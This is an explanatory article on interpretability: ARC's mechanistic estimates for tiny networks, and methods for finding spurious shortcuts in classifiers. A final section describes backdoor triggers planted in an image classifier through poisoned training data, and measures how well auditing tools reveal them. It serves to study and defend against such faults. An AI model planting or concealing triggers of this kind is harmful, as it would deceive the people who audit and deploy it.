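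A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, one could guess that a network choosing among ten positions has an accuracy of 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways. The first compares an estimate's error with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on small networks. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second, and typically gives the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points.

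The time a researcher spends finding the explanation doesn't count towards this budget, so they could cheat by writing the right percentage into the "explanation". To prevent this, ARC proposes adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the network, whose accuracies nobody could have written down in advance.

The second way, surprise accounting, counts everything that remains a coincidence. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a check that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit. ARC's account of the ten-parameter network relies on these checks:

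| What the explanation checks | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That $a_0$ and $a_1$ match to one part in $2^{11}$, in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The idea is that training made certain unlikely things true of the weights, and a full explanation shouldn't have to assume anything else unlikely. By the same measure, a list of 40 correct answers to two-way choices uses as many bits as the whole explanation, but it doesn't help predict the 41st answer.

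ARC didn't measure how much optimisation the network received, and wrote only that 40 bits "plausibly" matches it. The conclusion that the network is fully understood is therefore partly a judgement, even though the network has only ten parameters.

### Looser standards

Few of the celebrated results in interpretability would count as full explanations by this standard. Causal scrubbing, for instance, measures how much of a network's behaviour is preserved on sampled inputs. In June 2026, a researcher at ARC ruled out generalising from samples even for the inner parts of a network. If two units rise and fall together on 100 samples, an explanation may not assume that they are correlated in general.

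*Max of List* (2026), a puzzle from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, uses a more familiar standard. It supplies two transformers trained to find the largest number in a list, and solvers had to submit a clear notebook with labelled plots that explains each algorithm step by step. Under such rules, somebody could count as having decoded the 432-parameter network without being able to tell whether its accuracy is 95% or 90%.

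ARC asks for more because it wants to predict failures too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, so observing the catastrophe in tests would take around $10^{18}$ samples, but somebody who understood the structure could sample each condition separately and multiply the probabilities. A description in words of what the system normally does would not be enough to calculate the combined probability.

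But the standard is also strange for anyone who wants to know how a network works. A card player can know every rule of solitaire without being able to calculate how often a shuffled deck leads to a win. Conversely, ARC expects that the explanations it seeks may be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and that an algorithm rather than a person would read them. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

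### From four units to sixteen

The network with 32 parameters has four units, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC could have gone through its regions one by one, as with the two-unit network, but that would have taken too many checks to count as an explanation. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. They produced two estimates that take different amounts of computation and are roughly as efficient as sampling. They also built a network of the same kind by hand that reaches 99.99%. They are less sure that they fully understand this network than they were with the two-unit one.

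The 432-parameter network has 16 units, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. Each of its 16 ReLUs can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which gives far too many combinations to list, so ARC went back to the more usual method of looking for units with a recognisable function.

After rescaling, the researchers found small groups of units that take almost all of their input from one another. The first consists of units 2 and 4. If $u_2$ and $u_4$ are their activations and the network reads a number $x$, their new activations are approximately

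$$u_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 + u_4), \qquad u_4' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - u_2 - u_4).$$

To see what this does, one needs the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b .$$

If $a$ is larger, both sides equal $a - b$; otherwise both are zero. If $m$ is the sum $u_2 + u_4$, then unit 2's new activation is $m$ and unit 4's is $\max(x, m) - m$, so their new sum is $\max(x, m)$. This sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

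Three more units build on this pair:

$$u_7' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 + u_4 - x), \quad u_6' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 - x), \quad u_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 + u_4 + u_6 - u_7 - x).$$

By the same identity, each of them holds some maximum minus the latest number. Unit 7 uses the maximum of everything so far, unit 6 leaves out the number before the latest, and unit 1 leaves out the one before that. The sequence 2, 5, 3, 1 gives these activations:

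| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Units 2 + 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the last row, adding the latest number, 1, back to units 7, 6 and 1 gives maxima of 5, 5 and 3. Leaving out the 3 made no difference, but leaving out the 5 lowered the maximum to 3. The maximum falls only when the omitted number is the largest, and it then falls to the second-largest. A full set of these leave-one-out maxima would therefore show the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest.

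ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand. It uses all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. The zero in the formulas may account for many of its remaining mistakes. If at most one of the ten numbers is positive, the second-largest is negative and these maxima cannot represent it. This happens in 11 of every 1,024 sequences, or about 1%.

The hand-built network does the task better than the trained one, but it doesn't explain how the trained one works. ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to anything in the hand-built design, and the trained network can't simply be a copy of that design because it has 16 units rather than 22. The account of the trained network covers five units, and most of the other eleven have dense connections that don't separate into small groups. The five units' formulas are approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how the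 errors grow as units build on one another.

### Readers' attempts

Several people took up the problem in the comments under ARC's post. One of them studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted what each receives from the previous state, before the new number comes in, with the formula

$$a(\delta)\, M + b(\delta)\, \max(S, 0).$$

$M$ and $S$ are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and $\delta$ is how long ago the largest appeared. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 would be perfect, though it was closer to 0.95 for some subsets.

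For units 1, 6 and 7, ARC's account already implies a formula of this form. A leave-one-out maximum equals $M$ unless the omitted number was the largest, in which case it equals $S$ or zero. So $a$ should be 1 and $b$ should be 0 for every delay except one, where they swap. The fit confirms this using observed activations rather than the weights, and it also covers unit 8. But the commenter hadn't examined the other ten units, and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which it has to output.

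Martin Keane worked on that question. Removing almost any unit hurt the accuracy badly, so the network has no large idle part. Keane instead simplified the inputs by setting every number except the largest two to zero, and found that the network then got everything right. With these inputs, the hidden state moves along a spiral at each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. Keane called the spiral a "phase wheel".

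Another participant asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy mechanistically, by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of only observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step for a given pair of positions. Once these are fixed, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix. Three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variance in the logits when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87% to 93% when it comes second.

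This comes closer to a mechanism than ARC's account of five units, because it also covers the output. However, Keane's formula contains only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes on inputs with only those two numbers. Its 4.7% error rate must therefore come from the other eight. An accuracy estimate based on the phase wheel alone would be 100%. Keane was also unsure whether the result was what ARC had asked for.

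### Starting from random weights

ARC wrote that matching sampling on most of its larger models, including this one, would be a major research breakthrough. It has since concentrated on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from the known distribution of the inputs and approximate how each layer transforms it. They track the activations' means, how pairs of units vary together, and, for more precision, similar statistics for larger groups of units. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method beat sampling across a wide range of compute budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

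The method works best on wide, shallow networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error shrinks roughly as $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ their width, and $K$ the size of the largest groups of units tracked. For their networks, $L/n$ is 4/256, so raising $K$ by one should cut the error about 64-fold. The 432-parameter network applies its 16 units ten times in a row. If this counts as ten layers, the ratio is 10/16, and raising $K$ by one should cut the error only 1.6-fold. The comparison is rough, because the formula is for random weights that differ from layer to layer, but it suggests why the method is poorly suited to so small a network, even before accounting for the effects of training.

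In 2026, ARC opened a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes planned, to improve such estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers. Its announcement calls the same problem for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models". ARC hopes to start with random weights and then adapt the method to each step of training. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director gave less than 50-50 odds that finding explanations is not much harder than training the networks.

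### Different algorithms for the same task

Knowing a network's task may not reveal its algorithm, because several procedures often give the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed this for modular addition in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights led networks to learn different algorithms from the same training data, and some networks ran more than one at once.

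Two of these algorithms place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two positions on the circle and looks at which line through the centre it falls on. On an ordinary clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4, and all three midpoints lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. In general, if $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the midpoint of $a$ and $b$ is

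$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2} \left( \cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2} \right).$$

The part in brackets depends only on the sum, and the factor in front depends on the difference. The pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, therefore can't determine the sum from a single circle when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On the clock face, 5 + 11 also comes to 4, but the midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, where all the lines cross. A network can get around this by using several circles with different spacings.

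Someone who knew the task and expected the clock algorithm would find numbers arranged in circles in both kinds of network. To tell the two kinds apart, they would have to check something that isn't part of the task description, such as whether the network is less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle.

### What knowing the task contributed

ARC benefited directly from knowing that the 432-parameter network's task is to find the second-largest number. The formulas for units 2 and 4 follow from the weights alone, but someone who knows the task would naturally look for running maxima and could guess why leaving one number out would be useful. The task also defines the correct answers, without which there would be no accuracy to estimate and ARC's standard would need some other quantity.

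Knowing the task also lets people, and now AI agents, write a working network from scratch. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), all 25 scored attempts at writing a recurrent ReLU network to simulate a given state machine gave the right answer on every possible input. Explaining a trained network is harder because training may not produce the design that a person or an agent would choose.

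Knowing the task helps least in explaining a network's mistakes, because the task defines only the right answers. ARC's leave-one-out maxima and Keane's phase wheel both describe how a network could succeed. The ten-parameter network fails on two nearly equal numbers because two coefficients differ by one part in 2,048, which ARC could learn only from the weights. An equivalent account of the 432-parameter network would have to explain how eight numbers that are irrelevant to the correct answer sometimes change the network's output.

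## Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

People who audit a classifier usually know its task, as ARC's researchers did, but seldom know which accidental features of the training data it relies on. A network that classifies radiographs might rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image instead of the bones, and its accuracy would seem excellent until a different hospital started using it.

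In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much it helps to know which spurious signal to look for. They trained networks to rely on a signal they had chosen, then checked whether common explanation methods would reveal it with and without prior knowledge of the signal.

### Training networks to take a shortcut

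The researchers used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand radiograph, grading arthritis from a knee radiograph, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. They added a signal (a tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. In the hand images, for example, the tag marked the class "pre-puberty".

A network trained on such images might still ignore the signal. The researchers therefore calculated a spurious score for each network. They took images without the signal that the network did not already assign to the marked class $j$, added the signal, and counted how often the label changed to $j$. If $f(x)$ is the network's label for image $x$, and $x^{+}$ is the same image with the signal added, the score is

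$$P\bigl(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr).$$

A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Adding the tag to 100 radiographs of older and younger children would make a spurious network change its classification of more than 85 of them to "pre-puberty". The comparison leaves out networks between the two thresholds, so the study covers only very strong shortcuts. Weaker ones would probably be harder to find.

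### Heatmaps, concepts and influential images

Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of explanation. One type, heatmaps (also called feature attributions), shows how much each pixel matters for the network's output. The simplest heatmap measures how much a class's score changes when a pixel changes slightly. The researchers also tried three refinements: SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

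TCAV, a concept-based test, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images that contain the concept and others that don't, and trains a linear probe to separate their activations in some layer. The probe's weights give a direction $v$ in the space of activations $h$. The test then calculates

$$\nabla_h f_k \cdot v ,$$

which is how quickly the logit $f_k$ of class $k$ rises as the activations move in that direction. For the hand radiographs, the researchers supplied six concepts, including the wrist and several finger joints, which a radiologist would inspect to judge the child's development.

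The third type ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how much the network's error on a test image would change if a given training image had more weight in training. If the most influential images all have a hospital tag, the network may be relying on the tag.

### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

The researchers compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They regarded 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four heatmap methods for networks trained with the tag.

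| Measure | What it compares | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network's heatmap of a tagged image, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks' heatmaps of an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks' heatmaps of a tagged image | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
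| False alarm, against the ideal | Normal network's heatmap of a tagged image, and the ideal heatmap | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

A high score is good in the first row, where it means the heatmap points to the tag, and bad in the other rows. If the two networks' heatmaps of untagged images look alike, an auditor who has no tagged images would see nothing suspicious in them. If a normal network's heatmap also marks the tag, the auditor may reject a sound network.

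Heatmaps did mark the tag when the researchers used tagged images. But on the dog images, normal networks' heatmaps marked it almost as clearly. With the simplest method, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal was 0.76 for normal networks and 0.71 for spurious ones. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. Heatmaps were much worse for blur, even when the researchers knew about it, with similarities of 0.13 to 0.35 across the tasks.

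The results for untagged images are harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation scored between 0.64 and 0.75, so the two kinds of network looked rather similar. This method is partly insensitive to the weights in a network's higher layers, which may be why it also produced the most false alarms on hands and knees. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. Their heatmaps clearly differed between the two kinds of network, but heatmaps from two normal networks with different starting weights might differ just as much. An auditor also usually has only one network, so has nothing to compare it with.

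TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it didn't reveal the blur. When they tested only the six clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

The influence rankings worked for all three signals, as long as the test image contained the signal. They could also mislead, because in spurious networks more of the top-ranked images came from the test image's own class, which an auditor would normally take as a good sign.

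### What a concept test cannot flag

TCAV cannot flag a concept that nobody supplies, because it examines the network only along the directions it is given. Suppose one activation, $h_1$, represents the wrist and another, $h_2$, represents the tag. A spurious network calculates the logit for "pre-puberty" as $2h_1 + 5h_2$, and a normal one as $2h_1$. The direction for the wrist is (1, 0), so the test gives

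$$(2, 5)\cdot(1, 0) = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (2, 0)\cdot(1, 0) = 2 .$$

The results are identical for both networks, although the tag matters more than the wrist in one of them. Only the direction (0, 1) would distinguish them, with scores of 5 and 0, and someone has to collect images with tags to obtain that direction.

Testing more clinical concepts wouldn't help much. TCAV computes each score independently, and the scores don't add up to a fixed total, so an auditor could test every bone in the hand and see no sign that a concept was missing. If the scores were shares of the network's decision, low scores for all the bones would suggest that the network was also using something else.

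### Two hundred participants

The researchers also tested the methods with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They randomly assigned each person to one of two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious signals. The participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

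| Explanation | Not warned: normal network | Not warned: spurious network | Warned: normal network | Warned: spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method was effective without prior knowledge, because participants who had not been warned never conclusively rejected a spurious network. Participants rejected one only when they had both TCAV and a warning. Those given heatmaps or influential images were undecided even when warned.

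The medians are slightly more encouraging than that conclusion. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the spurious network one point lower than they rated the normal one, and one point lower than people who saw no explanation rated it. An auditor with such doubts might investigate further. Influential images lowered the ratings of both networks, so they seem to have made people more suspicious in general. The warning alone didn't help either, since warned participants who saw no explanation gave the spurious network a median of 4 and the normal one a 3.

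### Information that people cannot see

In a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that the similarity measures could not distinguish a useless explanation from a good one. They showed this with artificial heatmaps for a network that recognises simple shapes. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the cause-for-concern measure, while ideal heatmaps, designed to reveal the shortcut, scored 0.991.

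They proposed a different test. If explanations contain information about a shortcut, a machine should be able to learn to tell from an explanation whether the network it explains is spurious. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and noise across the image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They trained a detector on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The explainer divergence score is the detector's accuracy, where 50% is chance.

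The researchers ran the test on two datasets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. With heatmaps, the detector's accuracy was 72% to 83% on dSprites and 99% to 100% on 3dshapes. Its accuracy was 68% to 89% across both datasets with influential images, and 57% to 74% with a method that reads concepts from activations.

Most surprisingly, the detector could identify spurious networks from heatmaps of images that neither contain the signal nor belong to the class it marks. A person would see nothing unusual in these heatmaps, but the detector's accuracy was at least 98% on 3dshapes, though only 59% to 69% on dSprites. Learning a shortcut for one class seems to change how a network processes other classes too.

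So the explanations contain information about the signal, but an auditor may not be able to extract it. The detector was trained on 140 networks labeled by condition, and all the spurious ones relied on the same signal it later had to detect. To build such a detector for hand radiographs, someone would have to suspect the tag already and train dozens of networks to rely on it. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that their detector has prior knowledge and that people often cannot perceive what it uses.

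A detector trained on networks with squares and stripes would be much more useful if it also recognised networks with an unfamiliar signal. It could then warn the auditor that there was a shortcut, even though it would not name it. The published scores come from detectors trained and tested on the same signal, so they don't show whether a detector can do this.

### Grouping heatmaps

Some methods try to produce candidate concepts so that nobody has to name one in advance. In an early example from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a heatmap for each image of a class, automatically clustered the heatmaps with similar patterns, and inspected the clusters. They found that a classifier recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

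A few clusters are easier to look through than thousands of heatmaps, and the researcher doesn't need to think of tags beforehand. But the images must contain the shortcut, and a person must recognise what the heatmaps in a cluster have in common. The method also has the weaknesses of heatmaps. It would probably miss the background blur, and it might turn up a tag that a normal network ignores. An auditor can check whether the network uses the tag by adding it to other images and calculating the spurious score, which requires no further explanations.

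A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments, clusters the segments, and gives the clusters to TCAV as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step on their own images, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Sparse autoencoders and unknown concepts

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are best suited to this use. A probe on the original activations can't find a concept that nobody has specified, but probes and other simple methods have beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts that somebody has. In one evaluation with 113 such detection tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than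 classifiers trained on the language model's activations.

Their main example is a study of which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and asked a language model to describe what the headlines with each feature had in common. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an autoencoder. Researchers could then label headlines by whether they fit a description and test the hypothesis directly, so an unreliable feature mattered less than it would in a detector.

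Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer, although it may be familiar once pointed out. A hospital tag fits this definition, but a signal that people have no word for does not, because the language model has to describe the feature in words. They recommend finding spurious signals in classifiers as one application, but their main evidence comes from other tasks.

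*BlueGlass* (2025), a framework for AI safety tools, gives an example closer to this problem. An autoencoder trained on an object detector contained a feature that responded strongly to hands. In such images, the detector sometimes detected knives or mobile phones that were absent or hard to make out. The concept of hands did not have to be suggested in advance, but someone had to recognise them in the feature's 64 strongest examples from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The link between the feature and the mistakes rests on these same examples, so an ablation would be stronger evidence.

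### Telling a shortcut from a real feature

A list of features doesn't show which ones are spurious. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate the search for spurious features in vision transformers. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the cross-layer transcoder, which learns features that reproduce the outputs of a network's MLP layers. Its learned weights show how strongly one feature influences another. They looked for features that strongly influenced a class but were seldom active in images of that class. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, two shortcuts that earlier research had reported.

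The links in their map matter to the networks' predictions. When the researchers replaced the ten most important features for a class with their means in an ordinary vision transformer, accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes fell from 70% to 44%. Replacing random features lowered it only to 66%.

Chen and colleagues describe their work as the first to look for spurious signals without domain knowledge. But their method requires images of each class in which the shortcut is rare, so they combined pictures from ImageNet and two other collections. If every available radiograph of a pre-pubescent hand had a tag, the tag would be both influential and common, so it would count as a genuine feature of the class by their criterion. People also have to interpret the features.

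In a second experiment, they repaired a classifier that confused water birds with land birds because of the background. Its accuracy for water birds on land rose from 48% to 71%. They found the features to remove by comparing training images that had water backgrounds with ones that had land backgrounds, so in this case they already knew what the shortcut was.

*S²COPE* (2026) trains a model to propose visual concepts, described in words, for a collection of skin lesion photographs in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear next to benign lesions. The model was given no information about the patches, but its proposals included "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture". Inserting a patch made the original classifier misclassify 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had previously got right. After the researchers retrained it without the affected images, that figure fell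 to 59.9%. They used patch labels to choose which concepts to filter out, so identifying the shortcut still relied on prior knowledge of the patches.

Both approaches also have to separate what is in the data from what the network uses. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, makes this distinction explicit. It counts an attribute $a$ as a possible shortcut if the attribute changes the probability of a label $y$ in the training data:

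$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y).$$

A trained network may rely on only some of these attributes, so a causal test is needed to find out which ones it uses. The formula also picks out legitimate evidence, such as stripes, which change the probability of "zebra". Only someone who knows the task can tell that stripes are not a shortcut.

### How the data shapes the features

An autoencoder can only learn features that occur in its training data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found a good refusal feature when the autoencoder was trained on chat transcripts, but not when it was trained on web text. Similarly, if a hospital's tag never appears in the images used to train an autoencoder, no feature will represent it. If the tag appears in every image of one class and nowhere else, a single feature could represent both the tag and the class, much like the diagonal feature in the toy network.

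*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that even very large autoencoders miss many rare concepts. It proposes training a specialised autoencoder on a narrow subject, starting from a small set of relevant examples. This makes sense for investigating a suspected problem, but choosing the examples requires some idea of what to look for.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of activation data from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). An autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well, but only 29% of its features closely matched features in the one trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of features matched closely. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that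 another autoencoder would find the same concepts.

When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations to be as varied as possible instead of picking them at random, language models could usually describe the features better, but the reconstruction was worse.

More data may not solve the problem completely. In one experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a smaller sample eventually leads to the same features as a larger one, but the proof assumes that there is a single best set of features and that training finds it. An auditor who relies on one autoencoder could miss a shortcut through bad luck, so training several would be sensible.

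A feature may also be less general than its name suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that features indicating whether a language model can answer a question carried over inconsistently from one kind of question to another.

A language model can write the text used to train an autoencoder, which avoids depending on an outside dataset. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried this with Pythia 2.8B in *FaithfulSAE*. Two autoencoders trained on the model's own text from different starting weights shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% for two trained on FLAN, a set of instructions unlike the text the model had learned from. But for other models, ordinary web text generally gave features that were at least as stable. The method also can't be used on an image classifier, because it outputs labels rather than images.

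### Searching in words

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the auditor can send images to a classifier and see the probability of each class, but has no access to its weights, training data or even class names. The method uses an image generator to turn text descriptions into images, and searches for descriptions whose images get a high probability for a chosen class.

The search starts with "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws the picture and the classifier returns a probability $s_t$ for the chosen class. The program compares this with a moving average of earlier values,

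$$T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1},$$

to see whether the description is improving, and also checks how far $s_t$ is from a target. It turns both results into short written instructions. One language model uses these to suggest changes, another rewrites the description in at most 20 words, and the cycle begins again. Whenever a description scores well, the program draws a separate picture for each of its important words and keeps the five words with the highest probabilities.

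This is a form of feature visualisation that searches over descriptions instead of pixels. The generator learned from real images, so its pictures look natural without hand-designed assumptions about photographs.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes. For a convolutional network, the words it found identified the correct class 64% of the time, compared with 3% for random words. CLIPDissect, which uses the weights and a set of images, reached 77%. For a vision transformer, UNBOX reached 49% and CLIPDissect 27%.

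The words and pictures also suggested several shortcuts. Water and marine animals activated the class "snorkel" even without a snorkel, and scenes of people typing activated "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. These findings are plausible but hard to interpret. Carnemolla and colleagues point out that a description may differ from the class name because the network is biased, in which case a low score would mean the method had worked. It may also differ because the search failed. An auditor would need to test the suspected shortcut on real images to tell which explanation is right.

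For a more targeted search, the researchers gave UNBOX a hint by starting from "a picture of a bird" for a bird classifier. A vision-language model then described the pictures that the classifier responded to with high confidence. The descriptions included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds, which is the known shortcut in this dataset. The researchers had not needed the training images to find these words, but they did need them for the repair, which used the words to sort the images into groups and then retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the same retraining method used the true groups.

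UNBOX therefore replaces knowledge of the particular dataset with general knowledge stored in other models. It works only if the language models propose the right concept and the generator can draw it. This seems likely for birds and water, but less certain for a small hospital tag on a realistic radiograph of a child's hand, which Carnemolla and colleagues did not try. The search is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two powerful graphics processors, so a class that needs the maximum of 1,000 steps takes just over four hours.

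Signals that are hard to put into words are a more basic problem. UNBOX failed on the class "howler monkey", where the classifier seemed to rely on subtle textures in the foliage behind the animals. Changes to the description barely affected the probability, so the search had little to guide it.

The search would probably fail in the opposite way on Casper's digit classifier. Under his rule, almost any bright picture is far enough from the chosen handwritten 1 to belong to class 1. If the network followed the rule for such pictures, the search would reach a high probability almost immediately, stop, and return a description of whatever object the generator happened to draw.

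## Finding planted triggers and hidden objectives

An auditor who looks for a shortcut and finds nothing can't tell whether the network has none or the search missed it. To measure how well a search works, researchers plant faults in a network and see whether people who don't know the answer can find them. Casper, who also set the two labelling-rule challenges, built such a test with Li and colleagues in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted twelve triggers in an ImageNet classifier and measured which methods helped people to recognise them.

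### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common type of convolutional network. The researchers trained it further on ImageNet after altering or relabelling a small share of the images, about one in 1,500 or 3,000 for each trigger. They planted four triggers of each type:

| Type | What sets it off | Example | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture anywhere in the image | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
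| Style | The texture of the whole image | Elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Two of the patches and two of the styles worked only on images of one class. A green star, for example, made the network classify wallets as orangutans. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a routine test would probably not have revealed the triggers.

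The researchers gave 16 heatmap methods an unfair advantage by testing them on images that already contained a patch trigger, then checked how closely each heatmap matched the patch's position. Most methods still struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Only occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

The main comparison covered nine methods that don't need images containing the trigger. Each started from the class that a trigger produces, such as "cicada", and searched for pictures that would push the network towards that class. The researchers made 100 pictures per trigger with each method, kept the best ten, and showed them to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

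Three of the four most successful methods came from research on fooling networks. Two use an image generator trained on real photographs and adjust it until its pictures, when pasted into other photographs, make the classifier output the chosen class. The third, SNAFUE, then searches a collection of natural images for ones that produce similar activations. The fourth was plain feature visualisation of the class's output unit, using one particular way of encoding the image. With a different encoding, the same technique was among the worst, so the assumptions built into the encoding mattered a great deal.

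Visualising inner units that strongly influence the class worked less well than visualising the output itself. Visualising inner units had worked better on Casper's digit classifier, probably because only two kinds of unit mattered there. An ImageNet class draws on many features, most of them unrelated to the trigger.

People who saw the pictures from all nine methods together did best, though the difference was not statistically significant. The methods failed on different triggers, which is a good reason to combine them, but none revealed the style triggers. If people did no better than guessing on the four questions about style triggers, the best method's overall score of 49% implies a score of about 67% on the other eight.

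### What eight options give away

Part of that 49% is luck, which is easy to correct for. If a share $k$ of the answers came from people who recognised the trigger, and everyone else guessed evenly among the options, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{8} = 0.49, \qquad k \approx 0.42 .$$

The help that people get from the list itself is harder to subtract. Suppose a picture shows a greyish shape with a few thin parallel lines. On its own, it could be a comb, a fence or a radiator. If the list contains a fork and seven things without prongs, the answer is obvious. Picking one of eight options takes three bits of information, while naming one of 8,192 everyday objects takes thirteen.

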